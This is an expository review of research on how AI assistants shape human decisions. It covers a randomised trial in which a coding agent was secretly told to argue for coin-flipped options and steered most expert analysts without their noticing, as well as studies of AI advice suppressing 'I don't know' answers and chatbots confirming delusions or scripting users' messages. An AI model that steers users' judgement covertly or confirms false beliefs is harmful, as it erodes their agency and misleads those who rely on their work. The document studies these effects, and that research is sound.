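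A questionnaire cannot show who determined a choice, because that depends on what the user would have done if the assistant had favoured a different option. The nurse choosing a flat sees only one comparison, and weighing it up could feel the same whether or not it changed her decision. Users can feel that a choice is entirely their own after an AI has steered it, so researchers need to measure both what people feel and what they do when the advice changes.

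## Randomised trials of how far AI advice moves a user's choice

Researchers can find out what people would have chosen under different advice by varying the advice at random. Suppose an assistant argues for a flat by the river to a random half of its users and for one near the hospital to the rest. If most users in each group take the flat the assistant argued for, it has moved the choice, even if they felt they chose freely. The method works even when neither flat is the right answer.

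In October 2026 Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They tested the common assumption that experts still decide what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence, even when an agent writes the code and does the calculations. They describe this assumption in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic makes the agent they tested. Two of the three researchers work there, and the third was in its fellowship programme.

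### A lean set by coin flip

The researchers invented a farming cooperative, Greenfields, that offers its members an advisory service. About 40% of members have signed up, and the board wants to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The board will keep the service if productivity rises by about 3% to 4%, but it hasn't defined productivity.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out whether one thing causes another, analysed the cooperative's records and wrote a recommendation. They worked with Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. Any of these decisions could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, as 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) explains.

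| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

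For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point, and defend it with the strongest case the data could support. It was forbidden to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned options to favour, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of them guessed.

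### What the analysts chose

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured.

The 86% agreement rate includes analysts who would have picked the same option anyway. The flip rate excludes them by comparing how often users pick an option when the AI favours it with how often they pick it when the AI favours the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, then in 72 decisions out of 100 the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent's randomly assigned option would have matched it about half the time. Adding those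 14 matches to the 72 gives 86.

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. Herdağdelen and colleagues suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet, which would explain much of this influence. But the agent also influenced analysts who had already stated a preference. In these 38 cases, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. The estimated difference was 53 points (p < 0.001), though 38 cases is a small number to divide between two groups.

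One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before opening the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two decisions in the plan. The analyst agreed, typing, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

Expertise offered no clear protection against the AI's influence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the size of the effect did not reliably vary with research experience, self-rated skill, education or trust in AI. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, but an older experiment recounted by The Transmitter had a similar result. Estate agents valued homes after seeing listings with manipulated prices, which shifted their valuations as much as they shifted those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on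 the property and their professional judgement.

### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. The effect in the registered analysis was 17 points (p = 0.069), so chance could plausibly explain it. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether a lean made analysts recommend a policy that clashed with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

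Once the analysts had an estimate, the board's threshold left them little to decide about whether to recommend rolling out or discontinuing. The estimate depended on the four earlier choices, so the analysts did not keep control of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

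This is the best experimental evidence so far against relying on the final choice to protect a user. To change the choice of programme, the agent only had to persuade the user about hectares and weights, which an analyst might regard as technical details. The same problem arose in Simon's example of the Milwaukee playgrounds, where the board's goal could not be measured until somebody chose a substitute for it, and more than one substitute was reasonable. When the nurse's assistant suggests counting travel time door to door instead of by distance, she may also accept that as a detail, and then find that only one neighbourhood is left.

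KIberblick points out that a review only for errors will miss this kind of influence, because nothing in the finished analysis is wrong. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, makes a similar point about data analysts, whose code and calculations can all be correct while the conclusion depends on choices they barely considered.

### Whose reasons the analysts gave

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other. They could not look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

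Analysts who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily being dishonest. They were asked for their reasons, and someone can explain why yield per hectare is a good measure without saying who first pointed it out. Their answers about ownership are more informative, because the questionnaire asked about it directly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who followed all four leans were also about as confident as those who departed from at least one, averaging 71 and 73 respectively on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation).

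So people's descriptions of their work showed almost no sign of the agent's influence. Asking the person who signed a report would tell an employer little about how far an AI had shaped it.

### How far the result carries

Fifty analysts made 200 analytical decisions in total, enough to establish a flip rate far above zero but too few to show much about which kinds of people resist. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so registration gives less assurance than usual that they settled the analysis before seeing any data. A flexible analysis is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but the smaller estimates deserve more caution.

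The cooperative was fictional and its data synthetic, so no farmer stood to lose a subsidy. The participants knew statistics but were new to farming, whereas an analyst who had worked for the cooperative for ten years might have had firm views about yield per hectare. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) describes the task as fairly low in stakes and fairly neutral in values. She suspects that people resist more when a task matters to them and when the AI's bias conflicts with their own. That seems likely, though the trial can't test it.

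The agent was also instructed to take a side. An agent without that instruction might argue less, but it would not be neutral. When the researchers ran an agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so in normal use most analysts would probably get the same advice. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that teams using one model could reach a false consensus. Ten analysts might take their agreement on a method as confirmation when all ten had been given the same argument by the same model.

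The trial's biggest limitation for comparing stages is that no analyst worked with an agent that supplied only information, and none handed over the whole analysis. The agent wrote and ran code, suggested options and argued for one. The trial therefore shows that people who keep every decision can still follow an agent on most of them, but not whether they would have followed it less if it had handled only one stage.

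Even an assistant that recommends nothing can affect a decision. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examined 17,930 conversational turns from research that included a randomised trial of a career-reflection agent. People who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful, than people who did the same programme as a written survey. The survey posed each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when someone hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended most doubtful. Harari links the doubt to this pressure, but doubt could also have led to more pressure, because doubtful people hesitate more and so are asked more questions.

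### The analysts who worked without the agent

Eleven other analysts did the Greenfields task without AI. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analysts had used AI found serious errors of method or coding in six of the eleven analyses done without it (55%) and three of the fifty done with it (6%).

The gap is large, but the eleven analysts who worked without the agent had chosen to do so, and they may have differed in other ways that affect the quality of an analysis, such as how much effort they put into a paid online task or how well they knew current tools. A fair test would have randomly assigned people to work with or without the agent. With so few unaided analysts, two or three unusual people could also shift the percentage substantially.

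Even so, the agent probably prevented some coding errors. The comparison makes avoiding the agent an unattractive remedy for its leanings, since an analyst working alone may produce an invalid estimate. The analyst would then decide the recommendation but have little power to bring about what the cooperative needs.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

The Greenfields analysts had to choose, but people can often decline to. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if neither the nurse nor the assistant knows enough about any flat, the nurse rents nothing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI affects people's willingness to decline.

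In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could decline to answer any question, and some could consult an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong. The figures below are the average share of questions that people declined to answer.

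| Experiment | People | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 314 | 36% / 6% | Not tested |
| 1b: stored AI answers on request | 310 | 44% / 3% | Not tested |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3: reminders of the stakes before each question | 843 | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
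| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, whether people asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. People without AI gave this answer less often in the second experiment, possibly because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess.

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI only 9.2%, although they attempted more. The advice must therefore have led some of them to give up answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as to answer questions they would have skipped. People with AI were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.6 for those without it.

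Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. They had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of these incentives on how often people declined to answer, but they did not detect this in any of the three experiments. Incentives made people ask for the advice less often. In the third experiment, requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions, and the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so, since people could evidently override the advice when they had a reason to.

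The incentives narrowed the gap only slightly. With money at stake in the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of questions right, got 32% wrong and declined 41%, losing an average of about half a cent a question. People with AI got 16% right, got 76% wrong and declined 8%, losing about six cents a question, so they would have done better to leave every question blank.

Under these rules, answering is worthwhile whenever one is more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5, so it made sense for them to answer. Their mistake was trusting the advice too much. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Three leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so a person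 used to such models could reasonably have expected good answers. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right, or whether that would do them much harm.

### Doctors who adapted the advice

Doctors deferred less readily in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians descriptions of complicated cases. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans combining fluids with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every plan beforehand.

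In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, the AI system's recommendations were associated with better results overall than the doctors' actual decisions. The system did worse on complex cases, which were the ones the physicians faced in the trial. Each physician saw one kind of advice, and got none on one randomly chosen case so that the researchers could see how physicians did unaided.

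| Advice | Best-rated plan chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Does not apply |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid, but no kind of advice led to significantly better results than no advice.

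Physicians who saw a recommendation were still more likely to choose that plan, picking it in 26.8% of decisions compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. Bad recommendations shifted their choices about as much as good ones. A second effect, which Sivaraman and colleagues call advice adaptation, prevented many bad decisions. When the recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a plan one step away from it, for instance by accepting the fluids but changing the vasopressors. These neighbouring plans were among the best far more often than plans further away. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

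The "indirect influence" in the title refers to this movement towards neighbouring treatments for the same patient. A researcher who recorded only whether physicians accepted the advice would have missed it. This also complicates measuring agency, because a physician who rejects the recommended plan may still choose a treatment she would not have chosen without the advice.

Differences between the tasks explain part of the contrast with the Greenfields trial. The physicians worked in their own specialty, on questions where some answers were better than others, and chose from about fifteen plans instead of two. Their system also did less to persuade them, since it showed them a treatment, while the Greenfields agent argued its case in conversation. The 18.8-point shift towards the recommended plan is not comparable with the 72-point flip rate, because Sivaraman and colleagues compared advice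 with no advice and Herdağdelen and colleagues compared opposite advice.

The sepsis results also complicate the idea from the cockpit experiments that recommending an action is more harmful than helping the user understand the situation. The most prescriptive format did best. But all three formats gave physicians some information about which treatments to choose or avoid. None only helped them understand the patient's condition, so the experiment did not compare recommendations with that kind of help.

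### When deference is reasonable

Raz's test gives a partial answer. Its first condition is that deferring would help a doctor act better on her own reasons. She could meet it by deferring to a system that had proved reliable on cases like hers. The physicians' system had proved reliable mainly on easier cases, so they were right to treat its advice as a starting point.

Deferring to the Greenfields agent could not have met that condition, because its recommendation was decided by a coin toss, which carries no information about which measure suits the cooperative. The analysts had no way of knowing this. They saw an agent that had read the same data recommend a method and give sound arguments for it, so it was sensible to treat the recommendation as evidence. An agent's ordinary preference is harder to judge, because it may reflect what most statisticians would do, or it may be a habit from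 training that nobody chose.

It is also reasonable for people to defer on choices they don't care about. An analyst may not care whether farms are weighted equally or by production, but that choice could help decide whether the programme survived, and the board might have cared a great deal. The analyst could have reported the estimate under both weightings, or told the board that the answer depended on a question the board hadn't settled.

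The board's position also differs from the nurse's because she lives with the result when she follows her assistant, whereas the analysts were advising somebody else. KIberblick reports the researchers' worry that organisations treat a signature as proof of independent judgement. An analyst may be content to defer to an agent, but the board then gets the agent's leaning instead of the expert judgement it paid for, and probably won't find out.

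### Persuasion and passive deference

Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the trial a classic case of subconscious manipulation, according to 新智元, but that seems too strong, because the agent stated its view openly, gave honest arguments and let the analysts question them. Experts often change their minds in response to colleagues, and nobody thinks they lose agency by doing so. Someone whom no argument could persuade would hardly be freer. On Villiger's account, a person who adopts a good consideration from an AI's text as her own remains the author of her choice, and many of the analysts could restate the argument they had acted on.

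This defence is harder to accept because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and so which of two good reasons the analyst heard. Had it landed the other way, most of the same analysts would presumably have accepted the opposite argument and explained it just as confidently. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

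The analysts lost some of their agency at the evaluation stage because the agent controlled which considerations came up. Being persuaded did not in itself reduce their agency. A fair-minded juror who hears only the prosecution will convict, even if her reasoning is sound. The analysts could have recovered much of their agency by asking for the other side's best case. Agents could also offer that case unprompted, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest.

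Passive deference differs from persuasion because the person's own reasons play almost no part. If an analyst accepted yield per hectare only because the agent had already written the code for it, the agent had real authority over that decision and the analyst had only formal authority. The trial can't show how many decisions were of this kind. An analyst's repeating the agent's argument afterwards is weak evidence of persuasion, since people can borrow a justification for something they did without much thought. Showing each analyst the strongest case for the rejected option a week later, without the agent, would help to distinguish persuasion from deference. Analysts who had been persuaded should be able to answer that case or say why it changed their minds, while those who had deferred would probably be weighing the question for the first time.

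## Experiments with assistants that withhold the recommendation or expose their choices

The Greenfields analysts mostly heard only one side of each question. To try to prevent this, some designers build assistants that supply evidence or questions but no recommendation, so users have to evaluate the options themselves. Others let an agent make choices as it works, but show users those choices and the alternatives.

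### Evidence without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed evaluative AI, which withholds the recommendation and lets the user decide which options to examine. Miller acknowledged that recommendations may still be the best help where people make decisions at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a statistic called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*, it is

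log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)],

which is positive when the feature supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. Suppose a third of houses sell for a high price, and 60% of those have a fireplace, compared with 30% of other houses. The weight of a fireplace is then log 2. It doubles the odds of a high price from 1:2 to 1:1, so the probability rises from 33% to 50%. If the features are independent, adding up their weights gives the total case for each price band. When the bands are equally common, the model predicts the one with the highest total.

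A user who adds up the figures can therefore work out the recommendation that the assistant withheld. She gains the chance to weigh the evidence differently. Le and colleagues multiply each feature's weight by a number for how important the person thinks that feature is, so a doctor examining an image of a skin lesion could set the number for dense hair to zero. But the designer still chooses the features, so a nurse comparing flats can't give daytime noise more weight if it isn't one of them.

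Le and colleagues asked people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices. The third group judged prices most accurately. They were less likely than the first group to make the same mistakes as the model, but slightly more likely to disagree with it when it was right. They evaluated the prices themselves, but relied more on the evidence shown than on their own background knowledge.

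In a later experiment, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who got evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate overall than those who got only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9.

The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell real themes from false ones from the willingness to say yes. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations, then

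ability = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and threshold = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 7% of false ones is as good at telling them apart as someone who accepts 93% and 31%. If half the themes are real, both are right 81% of the time. But their thresholds are +0.5 and −0.5, so the first person's mistakes are mostly rejecting real themes, while the second's are mostly accepting false ones.

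| Help from the AI | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but this knowledge did not affect the threshold. Explanations, which designers often add to make users more critical, were associated with the largest shift in the threshold.

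The lower threshold was not clearly a fault. People without AI were very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16, and must have missed many real themes. In a forensic laboratory, however, accepting weak matches could put an innocent person under suspicion. The results favour evaluative AI less clearly than the table suggests. Each figure has a standard error of 0.06, so the gap of 0.10 between evidence alone and a plain recommendation could be due to chance.

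Summarising the evidence may not be enough to improve decisions in an emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians worked with no AI support, with a display that summarised the findings while a voice read them out, or with the same summary followed by a recommendation. Three-quarters of the recommendations were correct. Neither display slowed the clinicians down, but they did significantly better than with no support only when the summary came with a recommendation.

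The two displays did not differ significantly from each other, though, and the recommendation may not explain all of the gain. In a third of cases, clinicians answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Of the 203 times they saw a correct recommendation, they switched to it from a wrong answer only 15 times and gave it as their first answer 29 times.

Many of the clinicians worried that recommendations would bias them, but few worried about the summaries, which one clinician expected to be "pretty objective". Even an accurate summary can mislead by what it emphasises.

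An assistant that withholds its verdict can still narrow the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a skin-diagnosis system as an example of evaluative AI. The system first filters out unlikely conditions, then gives evidence for and against the plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The doctor evaluates the remaining conditions herself, but it is hard for her to choose a condition the system has filtered out.

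### Answering first and answering questions

Evaluative AI grew partly out of the older idea of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with AI in 2021. Le and colleagues describe versions in which the user gives her own answer before seeing the AI's, waits thirty seconds for it, or sees it only if she asks.

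Cognitive forcing gives the user the first attempt at evaluating and choosing. People who use it follow wrong advice less often, but it takes longer and lowers trust. Mastrianni and colleagues add that it can also make people reject good advice, and that users find such systems less useful. Radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice used that advice less, even where the AI was more accurate than they were. In another experiment, people under time pressure who saw the recommendation first answered faster and about as accurately.

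Deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation doesn't necessarily help people learn. In a 2022 experiment on nutrition decisions by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, people who decided first and then saw a recommendation learnt nothing measurable, while those who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation learnt more than people with no AI. This fits the generation effect, since people who had only an explanation still had to work out what followed from it. But Le and colleagues found a drawback in their house-price experiment. People who saw evidence only for the model's hidden prediction were more likely to depart from it when it was right than people who saw evidence for every price.

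The Reflection Machine only asks questions, which it bases on the data and the user's own analysis. Holmberg and colleagues argue for such machines conceptually but report no experiment. Harari's study of a career-reflection agent is a reason for caution, because the people the agent questioned most ended up most doubtful. Questions also direct users' attention to what the machine's designer chooses.

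### Agents that reveal what they decided

An assistant that withholds its answer is of little use to someone who wants a task done. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who needs an agent to find the price of aquarium tickets for fifty children and six adults. The agent finds a real price but assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the figure against the website, buys the tickets and has to pay a surcharge on arrival. Nobody could have listed every such detail beforehand, and an agent that asked about each one would be exhausting.

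Researchers have tried revealing these assumptions before, during and after the agent's work. Aporia, a programming assistant described in Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues' *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), reveals them before. A programmer types in a goal and gets yes-or-no questions, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers, with an argument for each answer. The answers go into a list that the programmer can edit, and the agent writes a set of tests for each answer. Fourteen programmers added one feature to a conference website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which ran the same model.

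Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Most sometimes watched an agent work to catch mistakes, but found its reasoning hard to follow. They then tested Sidecar, a side panel that works alongside the agent. It lists decisions the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests directions to explore. The panel has its own chat, which can't change the agent's work unless the user sends something from it to the agent. Sixteen people built small web tools or made videos, once with the panel and once without.

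Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington, showed people the choices behind AI-generated analyses after the analyses were finished. They asked 48 people with some statistical training two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each person gave an estimate, saw AI-generated analyses and gave another estimate. They saw a single analysis for one question and a "path map" of three or nine for the other, which showed how different choices of method led to different results. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards an extreme result as a fraction of the distance to it. For example, someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 15 scores 0.5.

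| Design | Work returned to the user | What improved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aporia | Choosing, on points the agent raises | 4.7% of the rules people described contradicted their code, against 12.1% with Claude Code | No significant rise in workload; some irrelevant questions |
| Sidecar | Evaluating the agent's choices and generating others | Considering new alternatives rated 6 out of 7, against 4 without it | Mental demand rated 5 out of 7, against 2.5 |
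| Path map | Evaluating several finished analyses | Movement towards extreme results lower by 0.28 | 138 more seconds of reading; material rated harder |

Of these results, Aporia's is the most persuasive evidence about agency, because the researchers compared what people believed their programs did with what the programs actually did. People who are wrong about this have lost control of the outcome without noticing. One participant, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when those users could open the papers.

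Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but that figure means less because Kasibatla and colleagues counted every answered question as a decision, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some. The agent also chose which questions to ask and which answer counted as "yes". Participants could add other decisions, but they had to come up with these themselves. Reversing the wording of the questions and seeing whether the answers changed would be a fair test of influence.

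Sidecar's benefits are mostly self-reported. One participant stepped in while the agent was still building a game, having realised they wanted a different one. But Pu and colleagues compared Sidecar with having no panel at all, so the extra chat may have helped as much as the list of decisions. They didn't measure whether the finished work was closer to what people wanted. Some of the extra effort was also wasted. A designer who cared about fonts and spacing got questions about an algorithm, and another participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared.

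The path maps most resemble the Greenfields trial, because both concern choices of method that a reader could easily mistake for technicalities. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative model or factor to adjust for. A design that relies on users to think of alternatives will therefore often fail. But the single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary analysis would mislead people. The alternatives came from specifications written by human experts, but if a biased agent chose which paths to show, it could shift the middle result, which some participants took as their answer.

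The estimated benefits of showing nine analyses instead of three were small and uncertain, and people reported slightly less productive effort with nine. So a user may not need to see every analysis if the few she sees are representative.

### More controls without a clear gain

In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of user control over an AI system for writing research proposals. They gave the system to 54 researchers and analysed the results for 51. At every level, users could choose and edit a starting idea. With low control, agents did the rest. With medium control, users could also select the literature, request changes to sections and choose among suggested improvements. With intensive control, they could also edit the text and respond to the agents' criticisms.

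| Control | Support for creativity (out of 100) | Effort (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.7 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| Intensive | 63.2 | 51.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 160 people to detect a medium-sized effect, so this is weak evidence that control makes no difference. The interviews are more informative. People spent less effort on coming up with ideas and more on checking citations and methods, and they had to check reasoning they had taken no part in. Handing evaluation back to users after an agent has written everything gives them a different job from evaluating their own ideas as they develop.

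Sixteen people called the finished proposal the AI's work, eight called it their own and 27 called it a joint product. Some people with intensive control still credited the AI, and some with low control credited themselves. Several based their answer on whose idea it was, which fits the view that an early stage can matter more than a late one. In the low-control design, the user picks the idea and the agents decide nearly everything after it, which is almost the reverse of leaving the final choice to the user.

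### Whether withholding help is paternalistic

Suppose the nurse, just off a night shift, asks the assistant which of three flats it would take. The system could calculate an answer, but its designers have made it show her more evidence instead. She could fairly complain that they have overruled her for her own good. On Raz's test, refusing her a recommendation protects nothing she values if the recommendation would help her act on her own reasons and she doesn't mind leaving this decision to someone else.

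The complaint is weaker when someone other than the user bears the consequences. A hospital that makes doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's is protecting patients, and the Greenfields board would have had good reason to require the same of its analysts. The complaint is also weaker for a trainee who has signed up to learn than for someone who just wants a flat.

For everyone else, the obvious answer is to let users choose the mode, so that the assistant doesn't withhold anything they have asked for. Aporia's participants said they would use it for critical tasks or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits. Pu and colleagues suggest letting users set rules for what Sidecar raises and how often. They also suggest that if the system infers a preference from a user's behaviour, it should propose the change and let the user decline.

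This answers the charge of paternalism, but it protects agency only if people choose the mode well. An analyst might sensibly pick the quick mode for a technical detail such as how to weight farms, and so never learn that the weighting could decide the programme's future. People also tend to dislike designs that make them think, so a company that follows its satisfaction ratings will probably drop those designs. Giving the recommendation only on request may not help much either. In one of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with nothing at stake asked for the AI's answer to most questions.

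One participant in the path-map study wanted the AI to show all the combinations along with its recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, however, people who had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives lowered their threshold about as much as people who had only the recommendation. So users may have to give up some independence of judgement to get the advice they want.

Under a more modest rule, the assistant would give a recommendation when the user asks for one, and add a warning whenever a different reasonable choice on its part would have changed the recommendation. It could tell the nurse to take the second flat, and add that the third would rank first if she cared more about sleeping by day than about the commute. She could read this in a few seconds and the assistant would withhold nothing, but she would still depend on it to recognise which choices are reasonable.

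## Records of use, workplace cases and surveys

Outside experiments, users or their employers, rather than researchers, decide which stages of a decision an AI takes over, and users often do this one message at a time. Chat logs, workplace interviews and surveys show which decisions people bring to an AI and how they react when it takes over more than they expected. Unlike randomised trials of AI advice, these sources can't show how often an AI changed a decision, because nobody varied what it said.

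### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe, wrongly, that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could leave her beliefs accurate but press her into ranking the economy above wildlife, contrary to her own values. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

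To protect privacy, the researchers had software read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of "disempowerment potential" in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

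The moderate rates below come from a chart in Anthropic's own summary of the work.

| What the AI might distort | A severe case | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
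| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates vary a great deal by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

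In one group of conversations about romance, users kept asking Claude what to say next. Claude supplied the exact words, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next instruction, sometimes more than a hundred times in a conversation.

### How the categories match the stages

Distorted beliefs arise mainly while a person gathers information, and distorted value judgements while she evaluates. The category of actions covers two stages, making a choice and carrying it out. A person who asks whether to leave her partner hands over the choice. If she has already decided to leave and asks what to say, she hands over only part of carrying out her decision.

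Generating options has no category of its own. If an assistant never mentions counselling to a user who is thinking of leaving her partner, it has narrowed her options, but the transcript doesn't show the omission. The rating scale does count biased information as a moderate risk to beliefs, so the software might catch a glaring omission, but it would probably miss a subtle one.

This study would probably also have missed the Greenfields analysts, who followed their agent's preference on most decisions. Their agent reported the data honestly and the work was technical, so the first filter would probably have discarded their conversations. The low rate for software development suggests that few people ask a coding assistant for moral verdicts or for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, but it is poor evidence that users control what their programs do.

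### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues measure the potential for disempowerment, rather than actual disempowerment, because they can rarely tell from a transcript what a user values. They draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and tells patients what is happening in their own bodies. The potential for disempowerment is therefore always present, but a good doctor acts as the patient would want. Similarly, someone who sends a break-up message that Claude wrote, word for word, may have said what she wanted to say.

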